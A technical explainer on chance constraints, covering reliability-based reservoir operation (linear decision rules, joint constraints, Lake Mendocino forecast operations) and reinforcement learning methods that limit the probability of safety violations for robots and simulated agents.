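The derivation simplifies reservoir operation by allowing storage to exceed capacity, whereas a real reservoir would spill, and by assuming that the operator can always deliver the release that the rule prescribes. Revelle and Kirby (1970), in *Linear Decision Rule in Reservoir Management and Design*, gave a more rigorous version that allows for evaporation and for failures to meet earlier commitments.

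### The price of a rigid rule

The cancellation simplifies the mathematics, but it makes the linear rule a poor way to run a reservoir, because the rule releases any surplus from a wet season in the next season, whether or not anyone needs it. Suppose the invented river brings 130 units in an average year and the planner raises the minimum release to 40 units a season, or 80 a year. A large enough reservoir could meet this minimum by saving water from good years for bad ones, but the linear rule cannot meet it at any capacity. It would need both $60+b_{\text{wet}}-b_{\text{dry}}\ge 40$ and $10+b_{\text{dry}}-b_{\text{wet}}\ge 40$, and adding the two gives $70\ge 80$, which is false.

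Houck and Datta (1981), in *Performance Evaluation of a Stochastic Optimization Model for Reservoir Design and Management*, found the same limit for a hypothetical reservoir on the Gunpowder River in Maryland. They compared the original rule with a more flexible model in which $b_t$ also depends on the previous season's inflow, for example with one value after a wet season and another after a dry one. With two seasons a year, the original rule could not guarantee a release of 99.2 million cubic metres per season with 90% reliability, whatever the reservoir's size. The model with two rules per season could guarantee 104.5 million cubic metres with a capacity of 200.4 million.

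At a minimum release of 96.2 million cubic metres, which was feasible in both models, the single rule required a capacity of 264.6 million cubic metres and the two rules 192.0 million. In a model with six seasons and two rules for each, raising all the reliabilities from 90% to 95% increased the required capacity by a third, from 123.6 to 164.9 million cubic metres.

Houck and Datta then simulated the reservoirs over 80 years of recorded inflows. The planner had allowed a 10% chance of each of three failures in each season: a release below the minimum, storage below the minimum, and a full reservoir. If each failure occurred at exactly its 10% limit, the rates would add up to 30%. The table gives the failure rates in the simulation, and the two rows in each pair have the same minimum release.

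| Seasons per year | Rules per season | Capacity (million m³) | Release too low | Storage too low or reservoir full | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 264.6 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 192.0 | 8.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 166.7 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 148.5 | 11.2% | 12.2% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 133.2 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 123.6 | 7.5% | 6.8% | 14.3% |

(In their discussion, Houck and Datta attribute the 34% to the single rule. Their table of results assigns it to the two rules, which makes more sense given the smaller reservoir.)

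With a single rule, the reservoirs failed at most about half as often as allowed. One reason is that the limit applies to every season, so the most difficult season determines the capacity, which is larger than the other seasons need. In the invented example, the wet season requires a capacity of 140, but storage after the dry season exceeds 80 in only one year out of ten. The reservoir is therefore almost never full after the dry season, and its chance of being full, averaged over the seasons, is closer to 5% than to the permitted 10%.

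Houck and Datta count it in favour of the multiple rules that their failure rates are closer to the specified 30%. This is a reasonable test of whether a model does what the planner asked for. But the comparison of capacities is then a little unfair, because in the two-season case the smaller reservoir failed twice as often as the larger one, and slightly more often than the planner had allowed. Part of the saving came from using up a safety margin that the single rule had provided by accident. In the six-season case, where the failure rates were almost equal, the multiple rules saved only 7% of the capacity. (The minimum release there was also further below the highest feasible one, which reduces the benefit of flexibility.)

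Other engineers changed what the release depends on. Loucks and Dorfman (1975), in *An evaluation of some linear decision rules in chance‐Constrained models*, compared several linear rules by optimisation and simulation. With any of these rules, a planner can commit to a release or a storage volume well in advance and estimate the maximum probability of failing to deliver it, though the actual probability may be much lower. In Loucks and Dorfman's own version of the rule, the release depends on the coming inflow as well as the storage, assuming the operator knows this inflow. Houck and Datta report that this version needs a smaller reservoir than the original rule.

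Later estimates put the capacity needed under the original linear rule at two to three times that of a model with no fixed operating rule when the reliability target applies to every season. Under the same target, a version of the rule that accounts for the current inflow needs 30 to 90% more capacity than the model. Applying the target to every season instead of to the yearly average increases the capacity needed under the original rule by up to 32%. A city that sized its dam by the original rule would pay for a more reliable reservoir than it had asked for.

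### One season or the whole year

The 90% in these models is the reliability of each season separately, but a water user may well care more about the whole year. If failures in the four seasons are independent, the probability of a year without a failure is $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so 34% of years have at least one. With twelve monthly limits under the same assumptions, 72% of years have at least one failure.

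Dependence between seasons can change these figures considerably. The share of years with a failure would be 10% if all four seasons always failed in the same years, and 40% if no year had more than one failure. River flows tend to persist, so a drought may cause failures in several consecutive seasons. Fewer years then have a failure, but those that do tend to have more of them.

A joint chance constraint sets a single probability for meeting the requirements throughout the year. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) gives conditions under which such a problem still has a deterministic equivalent, though generally a non-linear one. Looking up a single quantile is no longer enough, because the probability depends on how all the inflows vary together.

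The standard way to avoid this calculation is the *union bound*, also known as the Bonferroni approximation. If $A_t$ is a violation in period $t$, and its probability is at most $\delta_t$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{ or } A_n)\;\le\;\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_n$$

The bound holds for any kind of dependence between failures. A planner who wants at most a 10% chance of failure in a year can therefore set a separate constraint for each of the four seasons, allowing a 2.5% chance of failure in each. If the failures are independent, this is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the exact figure would be 2.6%. If they always coincide, 10% per season would be enough, and the planner builds for 97.5% reliability when 90% would do. On the Gunpowder River, going from 90% to 95% already required a third more capacity. Smaller risk levels also require estimating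 quantiles further out in the tail, where a few decades of streamflow records provide little information.

Andrieu, Henrion and Römisch (2009), in *A model for dynamic chance constraints in hydro power reservoir management*, consider joint constraints more appropriate for reservoirs, since operators usually want safety over a whole time horizon. Their example is a hydropower reservoir with two periods. The water level must stay between 1 and 3 in both periods with a joint probability of 90%, and must end, on average, at its starting level of 1.6. The inflow in each period averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Released water generates more electricity when the level is high.

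The best expected profit is 9.89 if the operator has to fix both releases at the start, and 11.83, about a fifth more, if the second release can depend on the first inflow. With fixed releases, the unexpected parts of both inflows accumulate, so the level after two periods has a standard deviation of 0.42. If the second release offsets the unexpected part of the first inflow, only that of the second remains, and the standard deviation is 0.3. This smaller spread lets the operator choose more profitable releases within the same limits. The linear decision rule also offsets the unexpected part of the first inflow, but it always offsets all of it, even when that isn't worthwhile.

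However, finding the best way to react is difficult. Andrieu and colleagues describe the second release by a list of 160 values, one for each range of the first inflow. A third release depends on two inflows, so even with 20 ranges for each, it needs 400 values. For a year of monthly decisions, the last release alone would need 20¹¹ values, or about 200 trillion. They therefore describe the method as efficient only for up to three periods.

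An alternative is to plan a short way ahead and revise the plan often. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Cohn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for four successive dams on the lower Columbia River: McNary, John Day, The Dalles and Bonneville. Every hour, the program plans the next 24 hours, carries out the first hour of the plan, and starts again with new data. Each plan has to keep all four reservoirs within their storage limits with a joint probability of, for example, 95%.

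The union bound would divide the permitted 5% risk equally among eight limits, an upper and a lower one at each dam, allowing 0.625% for each. This is wasteful if three reservoirs are half full and the fourth is close to its minimum. Cohn and colleagues' program finds a better division. It first ignores the joint constraint and finds the releases that earn the most, then calculates the probability that all four reservoirs stay within their limits. If this is below 95%, the program moves the plan towards a known safe one until the probability is exactly 95%. At that point it adds a linear inequality that rules out the unsafe plan, then solves the problem again, repeating these steps until the plan hardly changes. A reservoir near its limit ends up with a larger share of the permitted risk. When conditions are steady and equal at all the dams, the shares become equal.

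In simulations of the year from October 2023 to September 2024, adaptive allocation met the joint target in more hours than the equal split at every reliability level. It took 0.12 seconds to compute each plan instead of 0.02, which hardly matters when a new plan is due once an hour. However, its shortfalls below the minimum storage, summed over every hour of the year, came to 1,650 million cubic metres, compared with 1,365 million for the equal split, while the dams generated practically the same amount of electricity. These totals come from separate comparisons, which may have used different simulated inflows, so the difference is uncertain. Adaptive allocation could meet the target more often and still have a larger total shortfall, because the constraint limits only how often violations occur.

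The word "joint" can also mislead, because the protection a joint constraint gives depends on which events it covers. This one covers four reservoirs in one hour, whereas the seasonal example covered one reservoir over a year. With a 5% risk in every hour, a policy could comply and still have violations in 438 of the year's 8,760 hours.

The shortfalls in the Columbia simulations also depend strongly on the model of the uncertainty. A large release from one dam makes the inflow at the next one harder to predict. When Cohn and colleagues included this effect, the total shortfall was 13 to 34% lower than with a model in which forecast errors have a constant spread. They also used the constant-spread model to compare forms of constraint at 95% reliability. A chance constraint, a worst-case constraint and a sample of a thousand scenarios led to nearly the same safety margin, 2.23 to 2.26 standard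 deviations of the forecast error, and to total shortfalls of 1,771 to 1,922 million cubic metres. The shortfall was 4,428 million when they ignored the uncertainty and 1,365 million when they used a chance constraint with the better error model. At a fixed reliability, improving the error model therefore helped more than changing the form of the constraint.

### Choosing the reliability

All of these models need someone to supply the 90% or 95%. *Reliability programming* makes the reliability one of the quantities to optimise. In outline, the problem is

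$$\max_{x,\,\delta}\; B(x)-L(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\text{failure under } x)\le\delta$$

where $x$ stands for the releases, $B$ is the benefit they bring, and $L$ is the loss that the planner associates with a risk level of $\delta$.

*Reservoir management via reliability programing* (Colorni and Fronza, 1976) uses this approach to decide how much water to promise from a reservoir each month. Larger promises bring in more money but are harder to keep. Under fairly general assumptions, the problem has a concavity property that allows an efficient algorithm to solve it. *Reliability programing in reservoir management* (Simonovic and Mariño, 1980) applies the idea to a reservoir with several purposes. The program finds the best releases and the best levels of flood and drought risk together. Simonovic and Mariño warn that the computation may become too demanding when there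 are many constraints.

$L$ is harder to set. On the Gunpowder River, the six-season model has 18 limits, three for each season. At a reliability of 90%, they permit up to 1.8 failures a year on average, and at 95% up to 0.9. The higher reliability requires 41.3 million cubic metres of extra capacity. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does, which the planner now has to quantify. A planner who simply picks 90% has also made a judgement about the harm, but nobody can check it because it isn't written down.

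More modestly, Andrieu and colleagues suggest plotting expected profit against reliability and letting the decision maker choose. In their example, profit declines slowly over a wide range, then collapses as reliability approaches the highest level that any policy can achieve. The decision maker can at least avoid the steep part of the curve without having to assign a monetary cost to failure.

Sometimes there is hardly any trade-off between reliability and profit. When Cohn and colleagues raised the joint reliability on the Columbia from 75% to 99%, electricity generation increased slightly, from 26,597 to 26,618 gigawatt-hours a year. The lower limit on storage mattered most in this test, and meeting it more reliably kept the reservoirs fuller, so the water fell further to the turbines.

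### Counting forecasts at Lake Mendocino

The linear decision rule is rigid because planners choose it without knowing how full the reservoir will be. An operator knows today's storage, so choosing $b_t$ amounts to choosing the release, as Datta and Houck (1984) pointed out in *A Stochastic Optimization Model for Real-Time Operation of Reservoirs Using Uncertain Forecasts*. Their model for daily operation keeps the same inequalities but takes the quantiles from the distribution of inflow given the current forecast, which it derives from past forecast errors. The operator solves it again every day. Datta and Houck decided against maximising an expected value because this would require a utility function that captures the decision makers' attitude to risk. They thought such a function would be almost impossible to construct for a reservoir with several purposes and conflicting interests.

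Engineers at Sonoma Water developed a rule for Lake Mendocino that sets releases from forecasts and needs no formula for the distribution of inflow. Delaney and Mendoza (2016) describe it in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations, Lake Mendocino Demonstration Project*. The regional forecast centre issues 61 equally likely forecasts of inflow over the next 15 days, each based on a different possible course of the weather. A model calculates the future storage under each forecast. The estimated risk for each day is the share of forecasts in which storage exceeds 111,000 acre-feet, a threshold 5,500 acre-feet below the level at which water starts to flow over the spillway. The rule allows no forecasts above the threshold for the first six days. From the seventh day, the tolerated share rises, reaching 30% on day 15.

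Delaney and Mendoza illustrate the calculation with 8 February 1986, ten days before the largest flood in their simulation period. The lake holds 95,842 acre-feet. On the eighth day of the forecast, 14 of the 61 storage curves (23%) are above the threshold, but only 3.3%, or two curves, are allowed to be. The model therefore has to lower 12 of the 14, and it selects those with the smallest excess.

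For each of these 12 forecasts, the model calculates a schedule of releases that would remove the excess by day 8. One forecast exceeds the threshold by 10,603 acre-feet, which would require releasing 668 cubic feet per second for eight days. But under this forecast the river downstream has no room for extra water on days 7 and 8, so the model moves those releases earlier, giving 891 cubic feet per second for six days. This is the highest first-day release among the 12 schedules. The model repeats the calculation for every day of the forecast and uses the highest first-day release. Here that is 1,936 cubic feet per second (about 55 cubic metres per second), from the calculation for day 12. The operator releases this amount today, and the model runs again tomorrow with new forecasts.

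The result for day 8 would have been the same if the two worst forecasts for that day had predicted twice as much water. Engineers have long argued about disregarding severity in this way. Repeating the calculation every day limits the danger. If one of the extreme forecasts persists until the threatened day is no more than six days away, the tolerance drops to zero and the model has to account for it. When the lake is at this level or somewhat lower, the model allows releases of 2,000 to 4,000 cubic feet per second, or 24,000 to 48,000 acre-feet in six days. This could be enough for a moderate storm if the river downstream can take the water. In a severe storm it often can't, because flood releases have to stop when the flow at Hopland, a town downstream, exceeds 8,000 cubic feet per second.

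For the first six days, the tolerance is zero, which makes the rule a worst-case constraint whose uncertainty set consists of the 61 forecasts. The actual storm may still be worse than any of them. The 30% tolerance for day 15 does not mean that the lake will exceed the threshold 30% of the time, because the operator has two more weeks to react. None of these percentages is the probability of a flood under the rule, which engineers have to estimate by simulating the whole procedure.

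CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi‐Purpose Reservoir* (2020) reports such a simulation for 1985 to 2010. On 10 May, when the flood season ends, median storage was 33% higher than under the existing rules, and the frequency of floods downstream did not change markedly. The Army Corps approved a trial on the real lake for the winter and spring of 2018–19. Delaney's *Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino* reports that operators released water ahead of storms, storage stayed well below the spillway, and peak flows downstream were no higher than they would have been under the old rules. One season without a problem is little evidence about rare floods, but the trial did show that operators could follow the procedure in practice.

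The tolerance curve remains a matter of judgement. A lower curve would release more water early and leave more room for floods, but save less for the summer. Delaney and Mendoza recommend that future work optimise the curve and test several curves at once. Optimising it would be reliability programming with a separate risk level for each day of the forecast, and someone would again have to decide how much stored water to give up for a smaller flood risk.

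## Limits on the probability of violation in reinforcement learning

A reservoir planner can often work out the probability of a violation from the river's records. A learning program usually has only the runs it has tried, and it improves its policy by comparing what happened after each action. This works well for a limit on average cost, because the program can attribute to each action the costs that followed it. The probability of a violation during a whole run cannot be divided among the steps in this way.

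Let $z_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is safe and 0 if it is not. A run with steps 0 to $T$ is safe only if all of these numbers are 1, so the joint chance constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_0\, z_1 \cdots z_T\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

In a product, the effect of one step depends on the others. If a delivery robot scrapes a wall in the third second and again in the tenth, the first scrape makes the run unsafe and the second changes nothing. But the robot's position and speed in the tenth second don't show whether it has already scraped a wall, so no fixed penalty per scrape gives the right total. Researchers have either replaced the product with a sum or looked for ways to learn from the product directly.

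### Counting unsafe steps

The simplest replacement charges 1 for every unsafe step. If $U$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, then

$$\mathbb{P}(U\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[U]$$

The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of steps with a violation. This is the union bound from reservoir planning, applied to steps instead of seasons. If a policy's expected number of such steps is at most $\delta$, its probability of any violation is therefore also at most $\delta$, and any algorithm for limits on average cost can train it.

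The price depends on how long violations last, because

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\mathbb{P}(U\ge 1)\times\mathbb{E}[U \mid U\ge 1]$$

If a failing run has 50 unsafe steps on average, a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps forces the failure probability down to 0.05/50 = 0.001. The policy must then be 99.9% reliable, although the engineers asked for only 95%. The program can also meet the limit by making violations shorter, since a policy that fails in 5% of runs, for a single step each time, also has an expected count of 0.05.

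The expected count equals the probability of a violation if the simulator ends a run at its first unsafe step, because $U$ can then only be 0 or 1. Ending the run makes sense for a crash, but less so for a robot that briefly exceeds a speed limit. It also cuts off all later reward, which acts as an extra penalty if the later rewards are positive and as an incentive to fail early if they are negative.

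How much reward does the count give up? Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound. Any policy that meets the chance constraint has unsafe steps in at most a fraction $\delta$ of its runs, so its expected count is at most $\delta(T+1)$. For runs of 500 steps and $\delta=0.05$, an expected count of 0.05 is low enough to guarantee the chance constraint, while a count above 25 rules it out. The best reward under the chance constraint must therefore lie between the best rewards under these two limits on the mean. If $J^*$ is the best reward under the chance constraint and $\hat J$ the best under the stricter count, then

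$$\hat J\;\le\;J^*\;\le\;\hat J+\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the count problem, with safety measured as the average share of safe steps. The theorem assumes that the program can represent every possible policy. Chen and colleagues calculated the bound for a simulated robot that moves among obstacles. With a flexible policy, the possible loss shrank as they demanded more safety. With a simpler policy, which found safety harder to achieve, it did not.

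### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps to train policies in simulation for two real robots, a humanoid and a drone. They found that directly limiting the probability of a violation tends to stall learning. In the basic version of their cost, an unsafe step has cost $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and a safe step has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. The total over a run is then $U-\delta$, where $U$ is the number of unsafe steps, so the expected total is at most zero exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$.

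Mestres and colleagues made two changes that helped this work better in practice. First, they made the cost of a safe step decrease slightly with the robot's distance from the edge of the safe region, so the program learns something even from runs without a violation. Second, they discounted later costs by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma=0.99$. The humanoid makes 50 decisions per second, so a ten-second run has 500 steps, and an unsafe step at the end counts about 1/150 as much as one at the start.

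Their derivation shows what the discount does to the guarantee. No weight is smaller than $\gamma^T$, so dividing the discounted count by $\gamma^T$ gives at least the true count. Together with the limit on the discounted cost, this leads to

$$\mathbb{P}(U\ge 1)\;\le\;\delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the guarantee holds. For the humanoid, $\kappa$ is about 30. With $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives an upper bound of 3 on the probability of a violation, which guarantees nothing. The drone makes 100 decisions per second, and with $\delta=0.05$ its bound is above 100. Mestres and colleagues show that tightening the limit by a factor of $\kappa$ restores the guarantee. For the humanoid, a 0.07% probability of an unsafe first step would then be enough to reach the tightened limit.

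These bounds describe the worst case, in which all violations happen at the end of the run, so they do not mean that the robots were unsafe. Mestres and colleagues say their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

Their algorithm has no penalty weight to adjust. In each round of training, it first computes the step that proximal policy optimisation would take without regard to safety. It takes this step if the estimated cost afterwards is acceptable, and otherwise takes the closest acceptable step. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy stays within a margin of the limit. The margin depends on the systematic errors in the algorithm's estimates and on the number of runs per round. The experiments used fewer runs and larger steps than the theory requires.

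The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. In simulation, it violated constraints in far fewer runs than under the standard algorithm. On the squatting task, the method was safer than the Lagrangian algorithm at almost the same reward, and did better than constrained policy optimisation on both safety and reward. A fixed penalty in the reward did about as well once the researchers had found the right weight, which varied a lot between tasks.

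Both robots then ran the policies without further training. The drone avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues do not give a failure count for these flights, so the flights show that the policies work on real hardware but not whether violations occur in fewer than 5% of flights.

### Learning from whole runs

Training a neural-network policy requires a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. For a long time there was no formula for the gradient of the probability of a safe run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. If $G$ is 1 for a run that is safe from start to finish and 0 for any other, the gradient is

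$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe run})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each term in the sum is the change of weights that would make the action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The program therefore tries a run, and if it was safe, makes all of its actions a little more likely. After an unsafe run it does nothing. In the ordinary gradient for reward, an action gets credit only for the rewards that come after it. Here it gets credit for the whole run, including the steps before it.

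This discards most of the information in an unsafe run. A robot that drives well for 199 steps and then hits a wall learns nothing from those steps. The 2023 version replaces $G$ with the estimated probability that the rest of the run will be safe, as long as the run has been safe so far. The robot can then learn from the 199 good steps, and the estimate is less noisy.

A Lagrange multiplier balances safety against reward. After every run, the program updates it as follows:

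$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(1-\delta-G)\big)$$

With $\delta=0.05$, an unsafe run raises the multiplier by $0.95\,\eta$ and a safe one lowers it by $0.05\,\eta$, so the multiplier holds steady when one run in twenty is unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies during training, reaches $1-\delta$ in the long run. As with limits on the mean, this guarantees little about the final policy. The proof also assumes that the program finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier, but the version they ran makes only one small adjustment to the policy each time.

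*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit for the whole descent in 95% of descents. Over ten training runs per method, a lander trained without the limit stayed below it in 84.3% of descents, and one trained with a limit on average cost did so in 89.0%. The original gradient achieved 93.3% and the improved one 95.3%, with a reward close to that of the unconstrained lander. Keeping the expected number of violations per descent to at most 0.05 would have guaranteed 95%, so either the average-cost training failed to enforce that limit or the comparison used a looser one.

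Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that the gradient in the whole-run method becomes so noisy over long runs that learning slows down or fails. They tried a compromise that gives the policy a bonus at each step if that step and the five before it were all safe, so one unsafe step in the middle of a run forfeits six bonuses instead of one. They compared this with a bonus for each safe step and with the whole-run method, on six simulated tasks with 200 steps and a target of 95% safe runs. The table shows the percentage of safe runs, followed by the reward.

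| Task | No limit | Each step | Six-step window | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0%, 1,336 | 60%, 374 | 87%, 380 | 61%, 3 |
| Ball, circle | 17%, 204 | 63%, 103 | 84%, 143 | 81%, 18 |
| Ball, reach | 32%, 6.3 | 66%, 0.9 | 80%, 1.5 | 76%, −0.7 |
| Car, run | 0%, 516 | 56%, 241 | 88%, 230 | 87%, 71 |
| Car, circle | 55%, 86 | 75%, 55 | 82%, 64 | 96%, 27 |
| Car, reach | 71%, 4.5 | 89%, 1.2 | 88%, 1.7 | 97%, 0.0 |

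The window offers the best compromise on most tasks but never reaches 95%. Only the whole-run method reaches 95%, on two tasks, and it earns no reward on one of them.

Chen and Paternain also prove that a limit on the expected number of spoiled windows guarantees the chance constraint. Enforcing that limit would usually be even stricter than limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, because a single unsafe step can spoil six windows. Their algorithm instead raises the bonus when too few whole runs are safe and lowers it when enough are, much as Askew adjusted his penalty. This is less conservative, but it doesn't guarantee that the chance constraint is met.

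### Why the signal fades

A stricter limit makes the probability of violation harder to learn from, because the program learns about safety only from failures, which are rare under a safe policy. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of its runs. The whole-run gradient makes the actions in the other 98% more likely, but these changes almost cancel out because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over all the policy's runs is zero. The remaining effect is, on average, the same as making the actions in the failing runs less likely. Using only the failing runs therefore gives the same average gradient with less noise.

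Tangri and Calliess measure this with the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. If the failure probability is $p$ and the program estimates it from $n$ runs, the relative variance is

$$\frac{1-p}{p\,n}\approx\frac{1}{p\,n}$$

As failures become rarer, the gradient's relative variance grows at the same rate even if the program uses only the failing runs. With 100 runs and a failure probability of 2%, the standard error of the estimated failure probability is about 70% of the true value, and 13% of such batches contain no failure. At 0.1%, the standard error is more than three times the true value, and 90% of batches contain no failure. In those batches the estimate is zero, so the program lowers the penalty for violations. A batch with one failure gives an estimate of 1%, ten times the true value.

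Counting unsafe steps does not solve this, because those steps also occur only in failing runs. Limiting the count even makes such runs rarer, because it pushes the failure probability far below $\delta$. Counting does help the program tell which actions caused a violation, since it can attribute each unsafe step to the actions just before it. A cost that rises as the robot nears danger, like the one for the humanoid, provides a signal without any failures, but the engineers have to know in advance what nearing danger looks like.

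### Adding past cost to the state

The scraped wall was a problem because the robot's state didn't show what had happened earlier. The program can store this information. Let $y_t$ be the cost that the run has accumulated before step $t$, and add it to the state. The program can then charge 1 at the step where the total first exceeds the limit $d$, and nothing at any other step:

$$k_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_t\le d<y_t+c_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

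Since costs are never negative, the total can cross the limit only once. The expected sum of the $k_t$ is therefore exactly $\mathbb{P}(C>d)$, and the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on the mean, without the conservatism of the expected count. If any violation makes a run unsafe, a single yes-or-no variable recording whether one has occurred is enough, and it only doubles the number of entries in a reservoir table.

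A policy that remembers past violations can behave differently depending on how much of its allowance is left. Suppose a dam may have more than ten flood days in at most 5% of years. If there have been only two flood days by late December, the operator can keep the reservoir dangerously full with little risk of exceeding ten, and a policy that maximises reward will do so if this increases the reward. After the eleventh flood day, further floods don't affect the constraint, because the year already counts as a failure. A policy without a memory can't exploit this. An additional limit on the average number of flood days would make every flood day count, but it would again require choosing a second number.

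The memory also leaves the signal as sparse as before. Each failing run produces a single charge, and safe runs produce none.

### Limits on a quantile

A chance constraint is also a limit on a quantile. The cost exceeds 150 in at most 2% of runs exactly when its 98% quantile, or value at risk, is at most 150. A program could estimate this quantile by sorting the costs of 1,000 runs and taking the twentieth highest, but the estimate would depend on only a few runs.

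Tangri and Calliess avoid the tail altogether. Their method, Canary, estimates only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality then limits how likely a large cost can be, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge d)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for } \mu<d$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and rearranging gives

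$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}-1}\;\le\;d$$

For $\delta=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. If the cost had a normal distribution, about two would be enough. For $\delta=0.001$ the inequality requires almost 32 standard deviations.

Unlike a plain chance constraint, this limit takes the severity of violations into account, because rare and very large costs increase the standard deviation. In the invented example with three policies, policy B passed the chance constraint (a cost above 25 in at most 5% of runs) even though 1% of its runs had a cost of 2,000. Its standard deviation is 199, which makes the left-hand side of the Cantelli limit 887, so B fails by a wide margin. The harmless policy A, whose cost is always 20, passes.

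To train with this limit, the program needs the variance as a sum over steps. Here the accumulated cost is useful again. Leaving out discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big)$$

For example, if a run has costs of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7. The program then proceeds like constrained policy optimisation, but keeps both the estimated mean and the Cantelli limit within bounds. If no small step can do this, it first lowers the mean and then the Cantelli limit. Tangri and Calliess bound how far a normal update can exceed these limits, assuming the program's estimates are exact. No update is guaranteed to satisfy the chance constraint.

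They tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a risk level of 2%, training 30 policies with each method. In the first task, an ant-like robot has to run fast on a limited battery. In the second, a robot drives to a target among hazards, and in the third, a program crosses a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The table compares Canary with an algorithm that ignores cost and with constrained policy optimisation, which directly limited the share of failing runs. The violation probability is averaged over the second half of training.

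| Task | Method | Violation probability | Policies at or below 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No limit | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Ant | Share of failing runs | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Hazards | No limit | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Hazards | Share of failing runs | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Lake | No limit | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
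| Lake | Share of failing runs | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| Lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable method on the ant and lake tasks, but its reward was much lower. On the hazard task, a method that limits CVaR was as reliable as Canary and had a reward of 6.4, although the difference from Canary's reward is within the margin of error.

The ant's limit ended up about 6.1 standard deviations above its mean cost, short of Canary's target of seven. At that distance, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation probability, while a normal distribution would put it at about one in a billion. The measured rate was 0.2%, which is about a thirteenth of the Cantelli bound and about two million times the normal estimate. Of the two, Cantelli's inequality seems much the better one to rely on.

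Canary gives a steady signal when every run incurs some cost. The ant uses battery power at every step, so each run helps estimate the mean and variance of the cost. If a robot instead incurs a cost only when it hits someone, in one run in a thousand, only that run contributes, and as collisions become rarer, the relative variance of Canary's estimates grows as fast as that of the violation count. The method is therefore better suited to budgets that a policy uses up gradually than to rare accidents.

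### Tossing a coin between two actions

Under a chance constraint, as under a limit on the mean, a randomised policy can earn more reward than any deterministic one. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a constraint under which the policy, from any safe state, must keep the system safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They proved that, under mild conditions, some optimal policy chooses between just two candidate actions in each state by flipping a biased coin.

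We can see why two actions are enough by plotting each action as a point, with the probability of remaining safe on one axis and the expected future reward on the other. Randomising between actions gives all the points in between. The best point that is safe enough lies on the edge of this region, and any point on a straight piece of the edge can be reached by randomising between the two actions at its ends. If $\delta$ is zero, randomising does not help, because every action the policy might take has to be completely safe.

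Finding the best way to randomize between actions in every state is too difficult in practice. Shen and colleagues instead train several policies with different safety limits and measure each policy's reward and safety. They then use a linear program to find the best mixture, which needs at most two of the policies.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal beyond some dangerous regions, and the permitted violation probability was 17%. The shortest route, between the regions, was too risky, so the best fixed policy found always took a detour and earned a reward of 0.87. The randomised policy sometimes took the short route and otherwise made a wider detour, earning 1.83 with the same violation probability. Once the permitted probability reached about 22%, a fixed policy could take the short route every time, and randomising no longer helped.

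The coin raises the same objection as it does at a dam, because the operators could know when it has selected the riskier route.

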